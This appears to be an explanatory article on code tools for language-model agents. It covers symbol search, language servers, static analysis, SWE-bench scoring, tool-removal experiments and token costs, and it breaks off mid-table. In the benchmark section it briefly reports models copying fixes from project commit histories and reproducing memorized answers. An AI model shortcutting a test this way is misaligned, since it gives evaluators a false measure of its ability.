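# Code tools for language-model agents: symbol navigation, static analysis and code execution

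## How a coding agent uses tools, and how its work is scored

A coding agent is a language model that writes or repairs software in a loop. It requests an action, reads the result and selects the next action, until it ends the loop. An ordinary program called the harness gives the model its instructions, lists the available tools and carries out the model's requests. A tool call is one structured request from the model to the harness. The simplest agents have only a command shell. Others also have tools that human programmers use, such as a search that jumps from a name to its definition, an analyser that flags suspect lines without running them, an interpreter or a debugger.

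Developers add these tools because they expect a model working in a large codebase to lack information that the tools can supply. Published results differ on how often the tools help. Part of the difficulty is that a tool can fail to help in several ways. The model may never call it, the tool may return nothing useful, or the model may ignore what it returns. The model may also use the result and still write code no better than it would have written without it. The final score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

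### One bug fix, turn by turn

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, traced the bug to the `$` in `^[\w.@+-]+$`, the pattern two classes used to check usernames. In Python, `$` matches at the end of a string but also just before a final newline. Replacing it with `\Z`, which matches only at the end, fixes the bug. The run below illustrates how an agent might arrive at this fix.

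The first prompt contains the harness's instructions, a description of each tool and the text of Grosse's report, but none of Django's code. So the model starts with a text search, such as `grep -rn "class .*UsernameValidator" django/`, and the harness appends the two matching lines, which are lines 9 and 19 of `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. Next the model opens that file. It is short (25 lines in Debian's *validators.py*, a copy of the repaired version), and the faulty pattern appears twice, at lines 10 and 20. Researchers call finding the place to change "localization", and here it took two tool calls.

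The model then edits each class by giving the path, the old text and the new text, and gets back a brief confirmation. It asks for a test run, and the existing tests pass, but this is weak evidence because they presumably passed with the bug in place too. A better check is a one-line script that tests whether both validators raise an error on `"joe\n"`. When they do, the model submits, and the harness saves the difference between the old and new code as a patch that removes two lines and adds two.

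A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send the whole history every time. In mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal agent, each step simply adds to the list of messages that the model gets next, as the project's description, PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*, explains. The `grep` output from the first turn is therefore still in the prompt when the model submits, and the user has paid for it on every turn in between. If the starting prompt has $P$ tokens (word fragments, the unit of billing) and turn $i$ adds $a_i$ more, the total input over $T$ calls is

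$$TP + \sum_{i=1}^{T-1}(T-i)\,a_i$$

With a 2,000-token prompt and 500 tokens added per turn, six calls use 19,500 input tokens in total, although the last prompt is only 4,500 tokens long. Fifty calls use 712,500. Reading a 4,000-token file on the first turn adds another 196,000, because each of the 49 later calls resends it. Providers usually charge less for text repeated from the previous call, which lowers the bill, but the cost still grows faster than the number of calls.

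A tool that returns ten relevant lines instead of a whole file therefore saves money for the rest of the run, while a tool that the model never calls still adds to the cost because its description is in every prompt. Token totals get very large on long jobs. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 extended tasks, logged attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens. Some harnesses limit this growth by compaction. For example, SuperCoder, the harness studied in *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), summarises older turns once the history passes a threshold. The model then loses any details the summary omits unless it looks them up again.

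### Vocabulary from a ten-line program

The same bug fits into a program small enough to take apart:

```python
 1  import re
 2
 3  PATTERN = r"^[\w.@+-]+$"
 4
 5  def is_valid(name):
 6      return re.match(PATTERN, name) is not None
 7
 8  def register(name):
 9      if is_valid(name):
10          print("welcome", name)
```

A symbol is a named program element. The symbols here are `PATTERN`, `is_valid`, `register` and the parameters. The line that creates a symbol is its definition, and every later use is a reference. `is_valid` is defined on line 5 and referenced once, on line 9. A text search for `name` matches lines 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, but those lines contain two separate symbols with the same spelling, one in each function. A language server, the program behind "go to definition" in a code editor, determines which symbol each match refers to.

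To do that, software first parses the text into a syntax tree, a nested structure that follows the grammar of the language. At the top level, this program has four statements: an import, an assignment and two function definitions. `is_valid` contains a return statement, which contains a comparison, which contains a call to `re.match` with two arguments. The tree omits spacing and makes nesting explicit, so a program can find all calls inside `register` without relying on indentation.

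Static analysis examines code without running it. An analyser can establish that `register` calls `is_valid`, that nothing in the file calls `register`, and that line 3 ends a validation pattern with `$`. If it has a rule against ending validation patterns with `$`, it will raise an alert on line 3. Dynamic analysis runs the program and observes it. Calling `is_valid("joe\n")` returns `True`, which proves the bug exists. Calling `is_valid("joe")` also returns `True`, but this isn't evidence of the bug because the repaired program does the same. Running code gives certain answers only about the inputs tried. Static analysis can cover other inputs, but it relies on approximations and produces false alarms.

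### The bash-only baseline

Any special tool has to improve on the results of an agent that has only bash, the standard command shell. This baseline is stronger than it sounds, because a shell already gives the model access to `grep`, the Python interpreter, the project's tests and any analyser on the machine. With these, the model can improvise rough versions of most of the tools in this field.

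mini-SWE-agent is the usual form of this baseline. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and it runs each command in a fresh process, so that a change of directory in one command has no effect on the next. Its developers, who also built SWE-bench, the benchmark described below, had put a lot of work into special interfaces for an agent in 2024. A year later they judged that more capable models no longer needed much of it, and they report a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified with bash alone.

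The SWE-bench team uses the same agent to compare language models on equal terms, but warns that scores from the agent's 1.x and 2.x releases may not be comparable. The 1.x releases extract the command from the model's text, while the 2.x releases use tool calls, and the sampling settings also changed. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) also uses a bash-only interface as its baseline and compares other tool interfaces (how a capability is named, divided into calls and reported back) with it.

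### How SWE-bench builds and scores a task

Most experiments on code tools use SWE-bench or a benchmark derived from it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 93,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed test files. That left 11,407 candidates. For each one, they restored the code to its state before the change, added the new tests, and ran them with and without the developers' fix. They discarded candidates that would not install or run and those where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

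The agent gets the issue text and the old code but not the new tests, which fall into two groups. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check that the issue is gone. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch broke nothing. To score an attempt, the benchmark applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the code and runs both groups. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. The typical task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

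The Django bug is one of these tasks, called django-11099. Debian's *test_validators.py*, from a later Django release, shows what the relevant tests look like. There is one test for each class, and each lists names that the validator must reject, including `trailingnewline` followed by a line break. An agent that fixed only the first class would fail the other test and score zero.

### Resolve rate and the other measures

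The resolve rate is the share of tasks an agent resolves. Papers often call it Pass@1, meaning success on a single attempt. The best model in the original 2023 paper resolved 1.96% of tasks.

Pass^k is a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which all $k$ attempts succeed. It is easily confused with pass@k, which requires only one success in $k$ attempts. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, the standard estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which is then averaged over tasks. Xu and colleagues made ten runs per task and used $k$ of 5, 7 and 9. Two agents with the same resolve rate of 50% can have very different pass^k scores. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has a pass^5 of 50%, while an agent with a 50% chance of solving every task on each attempt has a pass^5 of about 3%.

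A search's precision is the share of returned items that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct items that it returned. Suppose the developers' fix changes two files, and an agent's first five guesses include one of them. Precision is 1/5 and recall at 5 is 1/2.

Papers define localization accuracy at $k$, or acc@k, differently. Bhola and colleagues count a success if at least one correct file is among the first $k$, so the example scores 1. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, requires every function that the fix changed to be among the first ten locations. Under an all-or-nothing rule like this, the example scores 0. Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

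Cost per solved task is total spending, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks solved. If an agent costs 1 dollar per attempt and resolves 40% of tasks, each solved task costs 2.50 dollars. If adding a tool raises the cost per attempt to 1.30 dollars but also raises the resolve rate to 55%, the cost per solved task falls to about 2.36 dollars.

### Where the benchmarks stand

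SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers, was the standard test from 2024 until early 2026. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for django-11099, the username bug above, character for character when given only the task's name.

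OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,865 larger tasks, some from private company code, with an average fix of 107 lines across 4.1 files. Scores on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying fixes from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

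To address the memory problem, SWE-bench Live uses tasks chosen to limit overlap with training data. Bellam went further and drew 300 tasks from its repositories, using only changes merged between June and October 2026, after every model in the study had been released.

FrontierCode addresses a different weakness, which is that a patch can pass the tests and still not be good enough to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches produced by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, though those agents had no chance to respond to review comments. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, maintainers write the grading criteria. A patch that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score. Some criteria test thoroughness, such as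 whether an agent that reads about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

These faults also affect experiments on tools, though to varying degrees. A task that no correct patch can pass fails with or without the tool, so it shrinks the measured difference. If 30% of tasks are like that, a true gain of 10 points on the sound ones shows up as 7. Memorization is probably a bigger problem for experiments on search tools. A model that already knows which file to edit doesn't need to search for it, so a tool that would help on a private codebase can look useless on Django. Results from SWE-bench Pro hint at how large this effect could be. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of those from private company code. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of navigating company code, which may explain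 most of it, but their figures cannot rule out memorization.

### Why a single run is not enough

The same agent can solve different tasks from one run to the next. Bellam compared two runs under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so should in principle give identical results. The two runs differed on 27 of 485 tasks. Bellam also cites work by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka in which runs of one agent with the same setup varied more than different agents did from one another.

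Chance in the choice of tasks adds to this. Suppose an agent resolves 50 of 100 tasks. The standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 40% to 60%. Now give the agent a new tool and let it resolve 56. If the two results came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, and a gain of 6 would mean very little.

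Using the same tasks for both versions helps a great deal, because the tasks that both solve or both fail drop out of the comparison. Say the tool wins 10 tasks that the plain agent lost, and loses 4 that the plain agent won. The standard error of the difference falls to

$$\frac{\sqrt{10 + 4 - 6^2/100}}{100} \approx 0.037$$

The interval now runs from about −1 to +13 points, which is much narrower but still includes zero. With 500 tasks and the same proportions, it would run from about +3 to +9 points.

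Repeated runs reduce the other source of noise, which is that an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If the agent had a 50% chance of solving each task on every run, averaging five runs would cut the standard error of the resolve rate on 100 tasks from 5 percentage points to 2.2. If it always solved the same tasks, only adding tasks would reduce the error. Real agents fall somewhere in between, so careful studies use more tasks and repeat the runs. Bhola and colleagues ran each version three times on 91 tasks and compared results task by task. Bellam used 500 tasks and five runs, and calculated in advance that the main comparisons could reliably detect gains in localization accuracy of at least 2.6 to 7.1 points, depending on the model and the tools.

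## CodeAgent and the first measurement of each tool's contribution

CodeAgent, which a group at Peking University released in January 2024, was an early attempt to give a model several programming tools at once. Some earlier systems had added just one. ToolCoder taught a model to look up library functions with a search tool, and ToolGen added an autocompletion program to keep the model from using undefined variables (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*). *CodeAgent* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) supplied five tools, then removed them one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Its models are long out of date, but removing a tool and comparing scores is still a common way to test it, and the problems with this method are easy to see in an experiment this small.

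### Five tools, four strategies

`WebSearch` sends a query to the search engine DuckDuckGo, and a language model summarises the pages. The researchers blocked sites that might give away the answers. `DocSearch` takes the name of a class or function and retrieves matching passages from the project's documentation. It uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks text by the words it shares with the query.

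`SymbolSearch` is the symbol navigation tool. Given a file, it lists the global variables, functions and classes that the file defines. Given a name, it returns the source code of the definition. It uses tree-sitter, a library that parses code into syntax trees, so it works without running the project. It cannot list the places that use a function, and unlike a language server, it looks up definitions by name alone.

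In one task the model had to write a class with two methods, `set_params` and `summary`. It used `SymbolSearch` to read the base class, found that it could inherit both methods unchanged, and saw that it instead had to write a third method, `_kernel`. Without tools, the same model got the class wrong.

The model uses the other two tools to check code it has written. `FormatCheck` runs Black, a program that tidies the layout of Python code, on the model's latest attempt. It can catch a bad indent but not a wrong formula. `PythonREPL` runs whatever code the model sends, inside the project's own environment, and returns the output or the error. The model has to write its own test cases because the benchmark's tests are hidden.

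Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of directing the model's use of these tools:

- **ReAct** has the model alternate between writing out its reasoning and requesting a tool, and it can stop whenever it likes.
- **Planning first** has the model split the task into subtasks, then work through them and call tools where it sees a need.
- **Function calling** uses OpenAI's interface for structured tool requests, so only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be in this test.
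- **A fixed order** takes the decision away from the model. It searches the web, then the documentation, then the code, and writes its program. After that it runs the format checker, and finally it tests the program and fixes errors. The model can repeat a stage, but only up to a small limit.

### Results on 101 tasks

The test set, CodeAgentBench, has 101 functions and classes from five Python projects. The model gets a description of a missing function or class and must write code for it that works with the rest of the project. Unlike in SWE-bench, the model doesn't have to find a fault first. The average solution is 57 lines long and depends on about three other elements of the project. More than half the tasks (57) come from a single machine-learning library, so the overall results depend heavily on that library.

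GPT-4-turbo solved 21.8% of the tasks (22) when given only the description, and 37.6% (38) when it used the tools in a fixed order. It solved 34.7% with either ReAct or function calling, and 25.7% when it planned first. The fixed order beat ReAct on all nine models, by one to four tasks. None of those gaps means much alone, but nine in the same direction are less likely to be due to chance.

Other models gained much less. Claude-2 and Llama 2 70B each solved two more tasks at best. Vicuna-13B solved one task without tools, one with the fixed order, and none under ReAct. The paper's headline improvements of 18.1% to 250% are relative. The 250% is for WizardCoder-34B, which went from solving two tasks to seven.

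Zhang and colleagues observe that more advanced models gained more. That is roughly right, though DeepSeek-33B gained 11 tasks despite starting only three tasks above Llama 2. They counted tool calls only for GPT-3.5, so we can't tell whether Vicuna failed to call the tools or called them and couldn't use the results.

### Taking the tools away

The removal experiment used GPT-3.5 with ReAct. The calls column shows how often the full agent used each tool, and the task counts are calculated from the percentages.

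| Version | Calls per task to the removed tool | Pass rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five tools | – | 30.7% | 31 |
| Without symbol navigation | 2.45 | 22.8% | 23 |
| Without documentation search | 0.84 | 26.7% | 27 |
| Without web search | 0.30 | 27.7% | 28 |
| Without the interpreter | 0.22 | 29.7% | 30 |
| Without the format checker | 0.17 | 29.7% | 30 |
| Description only, no tools | – | 19.8% | 20 |

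Removing symbol navigation lowered the score by 7.9 points, or eight tasks, while removing the interpreter lowered it by 1.0 point, or one task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that symbol navigation is pivotal and that every tool contributes.

The second half of that conclusion is too strong, because it rests on one pass rate per version, with no margin of error. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 agent setups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Their power analysis, as reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), found that detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36 runs. A loss of one task in 101, about 1 point, could easily be noise.

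Eight tasks is better evidence, but how much better depends on how many tasks changed in either direction, which the paper doesn't report. If eight tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way, the 95% interval for the loss is about 3 to 13 points. Usually, though, some tasks change in each direction. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, found that 19–20% of tasks changed outcome between identical runs of a database agent. At that rate about 20 of the 101 tasks would change, perhaps 14 lost and 6 gained, and the interval would run from −1 to 16 points. Symbol navigation probably did help, since the model also used it most and the worked example shows how it helped. The order of the other four tools is close to arbitrary.

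### A tool that the model rarely calls

Another explanation for the interpreter's low score, besides noise, is that GPT-3.5 rarely used it. At 0.22 calls per task, the model ran code about 22 times, so at least 79 of the 101 tasks never involved the interpreter. On those tasks, removing it changed only the list of tools in the prompt. Per call, the interpreter did slightly better than symbol navigation, with one task lost per 22 calls compared with one per 31. The interpreter's ratio is unreliable because it is based on a single lost task, but it does show that the 1.0 is a poor measure of the value of running code.

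Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, ran into the same problem when building a benchmark. One candidate task seemed ideal, but the agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool under test, so Jarmak dropped it from the comparison. The rule for dropping tasks has to depend on recorded tool use and be fixed before anyone sees the scores, because otherwise researchers could use it to choose the result.

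Zhang and colleagues could have avoided this problem by repeating the removals with the fixed order, which sends every task through the testing stage, but they didn't. Their results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short standalone problems, do suggest that the three tools that look least useful in the table can help. HumanEval has no project to search, so they left out documentation search and symbol navigation. With only web search, the format checker and the interpreter, GPT-3.5 rose from 72.6% to 79.3% under ReAct and to 82.3% with the fixed order. This result doesn't separate the interpreter's contribution from that of the other two tools, so later experiments that vary access to execution itself are a better guide to its value.

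### Tools that replace or depend on each other

If two tools each let an agent solve the same ten extra tasks, the agent can still solve all ten when either tool is removed, so neither appears to matter. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes this point about the parts of a neural network. If the agent instead needs both tools for those ten tasks, perhaps because it learns a class's name from the documentation and then looks up the code, removing either one loses all ten. Adding the two losses gives 20 tasks, twice what the tools contributed together.

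The losses in the CodeAgent table add up to 17 tasks, but all five tools together gained only 11. Some of the tools may well have depended on each other, although noise could also explain the difference. One tool could also have substituted for another. The interpreter ran inside the project, so a model without symbol navigation could have printed a source file with a line or two of Python. GPT-3.5 used the interpreter so rarely that it may never have tried this. Symbol navigation would have looked less valuable in a test with a model that did.

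One remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what a tool adds over every order in which the tools could be introduced. It credits each tool with five tasks in both of the examples above, and the shares always add up to the total gain. Calculating it exactly for five tools requires testing all 32 combinations, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran seven versions. *AgentSHAP* (2025) tests only a sample of combinations, but it scores each one by how closely the response resembles the response with all tools available, not by whether it is correct. A tool that turned right answers into wrong ones would still count as important.

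### What a tool does and what it shows

Even a clean result from removing a tool can be misread, because many tools both perform a task and give the model information. Khoeurn and colleagues separated these two effects. Their agent answers questions by writing database queries, and one of its tools translates a structured request into a query. The agent sees the real names of tables and columns only in the translated query, so removing the translator also removes those names.

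So they added a third version, in which a simple lookup gives the agent the names but translates nothing. If $A$ is the success rate with the translator, $C$ the rate without it and $S$ the rate with the lookup, then

$$A - C = (A - S) + (S - C)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the translation and the second is that of seeing the names. On one set of 197 tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $A$ was 64.8%, $C$ was 58.2% and $S$ was 83.1%. Seeing the names therefore raised the agent's score by 24.9 points, and the translation lowered it by 18.3. A researcher who ran an ordinary removal experiment would see only the net loss of 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and might conclude that the translator hardly matters.

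How much an agent loses without a tool also depends on what it can guess. In another set of tasks, Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the table and column names with meaningless codes. Gemini's success rate then fell from 76.8% to 22.2% without the translator, which made the translator look indispensable. But the lookup still outperformed the translator, 87.4% to 79.0%. These results come from one agent with a rather limited translator, and a better translator might have been worth including, but the method would work just as well for testing a code search tool.

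CodeAgent was not tested with a plain file viewer in place of the lookup, so the eight tasks could reflect the value of jumping straight to a definition or just the value of seeing the project's code at all.

The no-tools baseline mixes in further differences, because it had only the task description. It lacked the project's code, a convenient way to search it and the agent's chances to revise. Extra attempts can matter a lot. Jarmak cites a re-evaluation by Kapoor and colleagues in which simply retrying the model on HumanEval could match more elaborate agents at a fraction of the cost. GPT-3.5's gain of 11 tasks therefore combines the effects of access to the code, the form of that access and extra attempts. Zhang and colleagues did check for memorization by replacing names in the task descriptions and rearranging the project's files. They report slightly lower but comparable results, without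 giving figures.

### Once agents had a shell

Coding agents now usually start with a shell, which supplies much of what CodeAgent's baseline lacked. The initial agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) has only a shell and a file editor. Researchers who add other tools tend to keep the shell. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) describes an agent that reruns the experiments behind published tables. The agent's developers found the shell sufficient for most of the work and added one special tool to format the results correctly.

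Having only dedicated tools and no shell can even be a handicap. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of office-work agents, a shell interface outperformed one with only dedicated tools on both benchmarks, by a wider margin on one. Office work differs from programming, but the result may still apply, since a programmer's shell has, if anything, more useful tools.

This changes what a removal experiment measures. If Zhang and colleagues took symbol navigation away from a current agent, the agent could run `grep` for the class name and open the file. It might need an extra call or two and have to read through some false matches, but it would still see the code. The experiment would then compare looking up a definition with searching for its text, and there is no reason to expect a gap close to eight tasks in 101.

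## Following a name to its definition and uses

An agent with a shell can look for a function's uses by searching the code for the function's name, searching the syntax tree, or querying a language server. The three methods return different lines, and a short program shows why.

### One name, three searches

```python
# names.py
 1  def check(name):
 2      return name.isalnum()

# signup.py
 1  import names
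 2
 3  class Form:
 4      def check(self):
 5          return True
 6
 7  def register(form: Form, name):
 8      # check() rejects spaces
 9      if names.check(name):
10          return form.check()
11
12  def run(rule, name):
13      return getattr(names, rule)(name)
14
15  run("check", "joe")
```

Suppose a developer wants `check` in `names.py` to reject more names, and first needs to find what calls it. Two lines of `signup.py` call it. Line 9 does so directly, and line 13 does so through `getattr`, which fetches a function by a name held in a string. The string `"check"` comes from line 15. The file also contains a comment about the function and an unrelated method with the same name.

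| Line of `signup.py` | Content | Text search | Syntax tree | Language server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unrelated method named `check` | found | – | – |
| 8 | Comment | found | – | – |
| 9 | Direct call | found | found | found |
| 10 | Call to the unrelated method | found | found | – |
| 13 | Indirect call | – | – | – |
| 15 | The string `"check"` | found | – | – |

A text search for `check` returns five lines, and the model has to work out which ones matter. Line 15 matters because its string is the only clue to the call on line 13. If the program read that string from a database, the text search would miss the call too, and only running the program would reveal it.

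The syntax-tree search uses the pattern `$X.check($$$)`, where `$X` stands for any single expression and `$$$` for any arguments. It skips lines 8 and 15 because comments and strings are separate kinds of node in the tree, but it matches both lines 9 and 10 because they have the same structure. The narrower pattern `names.check($$$)` would return only line 9 here, but it would miss the call `check(name)` in any file that began with `from names import check`.

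A language server works out what each name refers to. On line 9 it follows `names` to the import on line 1, and from there to the function in `names.py`. On line 10 it uses the declared type of `form` to reach the method in `Form`, so it leaves line 10 out. It returns only line 9. Its precision is therefore 1, and its recall is 1/2 because there are two calls it should return. It can't resolve line 13 because `rule` could hold any string. Without the type declaration on line 7, many servers also couldn't connect line 10 to either version of `check`.

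Some products, such as Amazon's coding agent Kiro, offer both kinds of structural search. According to Kiro's documentation, *Code intelligence*, its built-in parser covers 18 languages and can search for symbols by name, outline a file, and find or rewrite code that fits a pattern. Kiro needs a language server to find references, jump from a use to its definition, or rename a symbol.

### What a language server accepts and returns

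The Language Server Protocol (LSP) lets one server per language work with any editor. The server runs as a separate process and exchanges structured messages with the editor, as Microsoft's *Language Server Protocol* explains. Four kinds of message matter most for agents:

- A definition request contains a file and a cursor position, and the server returns the file and range where the definition is. Lines and characters count from zero. For the call on line 9, the editor sends line 8, character 13, and gets back `names.py`, line 0, characters 4 to 9.
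- A references request also starts from a position. The reply is a list of such ranges.
- A rename request adds the new name. The server returns a set of text edits, which the editor then applies.
- Diagnostics are errors and warnings that the server sends after a file changes, and an agent can use them as feedback on its own edits.

Once the editor has opened a file, the server relies on the editor's copy instead of the one on disk. Agents often change files with shell commands, so the server may answer from old text unless the harness reports each change.

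Microsoft credits much of the Language Server Protocol's success to its simple data types, such as files and cursor positions, which are easier to standardise across languages than syntax trees. Cursor positions suit a human user, whose cursor is already on the name in question, but they suit a model less well because it has no cursor.

### Wrapping the server for a model

Developers therefore put a layer of software between the model and the server, and they must decide how the model should specify a symbol. The tools in Docker's *LSP Tool* follow the protocol in requiring a file, a line and a character, though they count from one rather than zero. The model can copy the line number from a text search, but it usually has to count the characters itself, and a small miscount can select a different symbol.

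*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OPENDEV, an open-source terminal agent that takes a symbol's name instead. Its `find_symbol` tool accepts a full name such as `Form.check`, a partial one such as `check`, or a wildcard. The wrapper finds the matching position, chooses a server from the file's extension and translates the request. A partial name can be ambiguous, which is the problem the server was supposed to solve. In the example above, `check` would match both the function and the method. OPENDEV returns every match with its full name, and the model has to choose.

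The next decision is how much code to return. The protocol supplies only positions, so if a wrapper passes them on unchanged, the model has to open each file to see the code. `find_symbol` adds the first 200 characters of the definition. The definition tool in *ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026), a system for translating projects between programming languages, returns the whole function. Returning more code can save later calls but makes the prompt longer.

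OPENDEV has six symbol tools. Besides `find_symbol`, one lists references and four edit code by renaming a symbol, replacing a function's body, or inserting code before or after a symbol. The rename tool applies the server's edits from the bottom of each file upwards, so that no edit shifts the line numbers of the remaining ones. It doesn't change comments or strings. Bui considered building these tools on tree-sitter, the parser CodeAgent used, but rejected it because it doesn't resolve types or track references between files.

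Servers also differ in which features they support. Docker's agent reads the list of features that a server sends at startup and hides the tools that the server doesn't support, so the model can't waste a turn on a request that would fail.

Starting a server takes time, so OPENDEV starts one only at the first query and then reuses it for every file in that language. It also caches replies under a hash of the file's contents, a short code that changes whenever the file does. This works for an outline, which depends on one file. A list of references would need a different key, because a new call in another file doesn't change the hash of the file that defines the function.

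### A cold index

A language server that has just started can return an incomplete list of references without warning. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) reports this with pyright, a language server for Python (this is a different Xu from the one behind *The Devil Is in the Interface*). Xu asked pyright for references to a function in requests, a popular library for web requests. The query started from the function's definition, as it naturally would before a rename, and returned only that definition. Waiting 40 seconds made no difference. After Xu's harness opened every source file, the same query returned 14 results.

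Warming the index like this took about 15 seconds per attempt, even though the library has only 19 files. A TypeScript server similarly returned only one reference to a function that appears in 108 files, until it finished indexing about 10 seconds later. Results also depend on the server. Of 15 references to one function, pyright found 14 and another Python server found only 5.

These failures are dangerous because a short list looks like a valid answer. A model that gets back only the definition could conclude that nothing calls the function and delete it. Serena, an open-source program that gives agents access to language servers, can build an index in advance and save it to disk. It also waits when necessary before returning references from other files. Kiro shows users which servers are still starting, and its troubleshooting guide lists unfinished indexing as one reason a search may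 find nothing.

### Which agents include one

Most coding agents still used text search by default in April 2026, according to Thoughtworks' *Code intelligence as agentic tooling* (2026). Several, including Claude Code and OpenCode, could also use a language server. Serena and JetBrains offer similar features to other agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect tools to a model. In February, Microsoft (2026) added a `find_symbol` tool to Copilot's agent mode in a preview version of Visual Studio.

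According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's LSP tool stays inactive until the user installs both a plugin for the language and the language server. The tool isn't available in cloud sessions. On macOS and Linux, the model normally searches with `find` and `grep` through the shell.

### Does a language server save tokens?

Makers of these tools often claim that they save tokens. Xu found many such claims but almost no measurements, and set out to supply some in a study dated June 2026. The main experiments compared four setups with the same model, tasks and prompt structure:

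- text search only
- a language server only, with tools for references, definitions and file outlines
- both, with the model free to choose
- both, with an instruction to try the language server first

The model could read and edit files in every setup. Xu also planned a fifth, with text search and a fixed map of the project's function signatures, but did not run it.

The main measure is tokens-to-success, the average number of tokens in attempts that succeed. For setup $c$ on task $t$, with attempts numbered by $r$, it is

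$$\mathrm{T2S}(c,t)=\frac{\sum_{r\ \text{successful}}\mathrm{tokens}(c,t,r)}{\text{number of successful attempts}}$$

The formula excludes tokens used in failed runs. If a setup succeeds once with 1,000 tokens and fails once with 9,000, its tokens-to-success is 1,000, even though it used 10,000 tokens to solve one task. Xu's rule is therefore to report the success rate next to every token count.

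In the first task, localization, Xu gave each model six issues about requests from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and asked it to name the files that needed to change. Each model made three attempts per issue in each setup.

| Model | Tokens with text search | Tokens with language server | Difference | Share of searches using the server when free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
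| Opus 4.8 | 920 | 971 | +6% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 606 | 1,319 | +118% | 4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 11,911 | 8,799 | −26% | 6% |

Most of these issues name the function or class at fault, so a text search finds it directly. Opus succeeded on every attempt with either tool alone. When told to try the language server first, it still made 51 text searches and only 4 server queries, and it succeeded on 16 of 18 attempts (89%). Haiku needed more than 13 turns per task with text search, so it had more to gain from cleaner results.

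Xu concludes that a language server helps weak models but makes strong ones use more tokens, with the increase growing as models improve. Haiku's savings fit this conclusion, but the other results don't, because token use rose much less for Opus than for the weaker Sonnet. The comparison between models also breaks Xu's own rule, because it gives no success rates for Sonnet or Haiku. Haiku may have used fewer tokens partly because it succeeded on a different set of attempts.

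The totals for Opus are also surprisingly low. It made about three text searches per attempt, and each new turn resends the issue and the tool descriptions, so one would expect well over 920 tokens. The counts may leave out some of the input. Even if they are complete, a difference of 51 tokens on six tasks is too small to support a conclusion. The more useful result is that Opus never called the language server when it had the choice, so adding one changed almost nothing.

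### Listing every call

A language server should do better when the task is to find everything that calls a function. Xu chose five functions in requests and compared each model's list with the references that pyright returned. The score, F1, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only when both are. These are the results for Opus 4.8:

| Setup | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens |
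|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search only | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.706 | 1,136 |
| Language server only | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.778 | 1,347 |
| Free choice | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.706 | 1,354 |
| Server first | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.710 | 1,499 |

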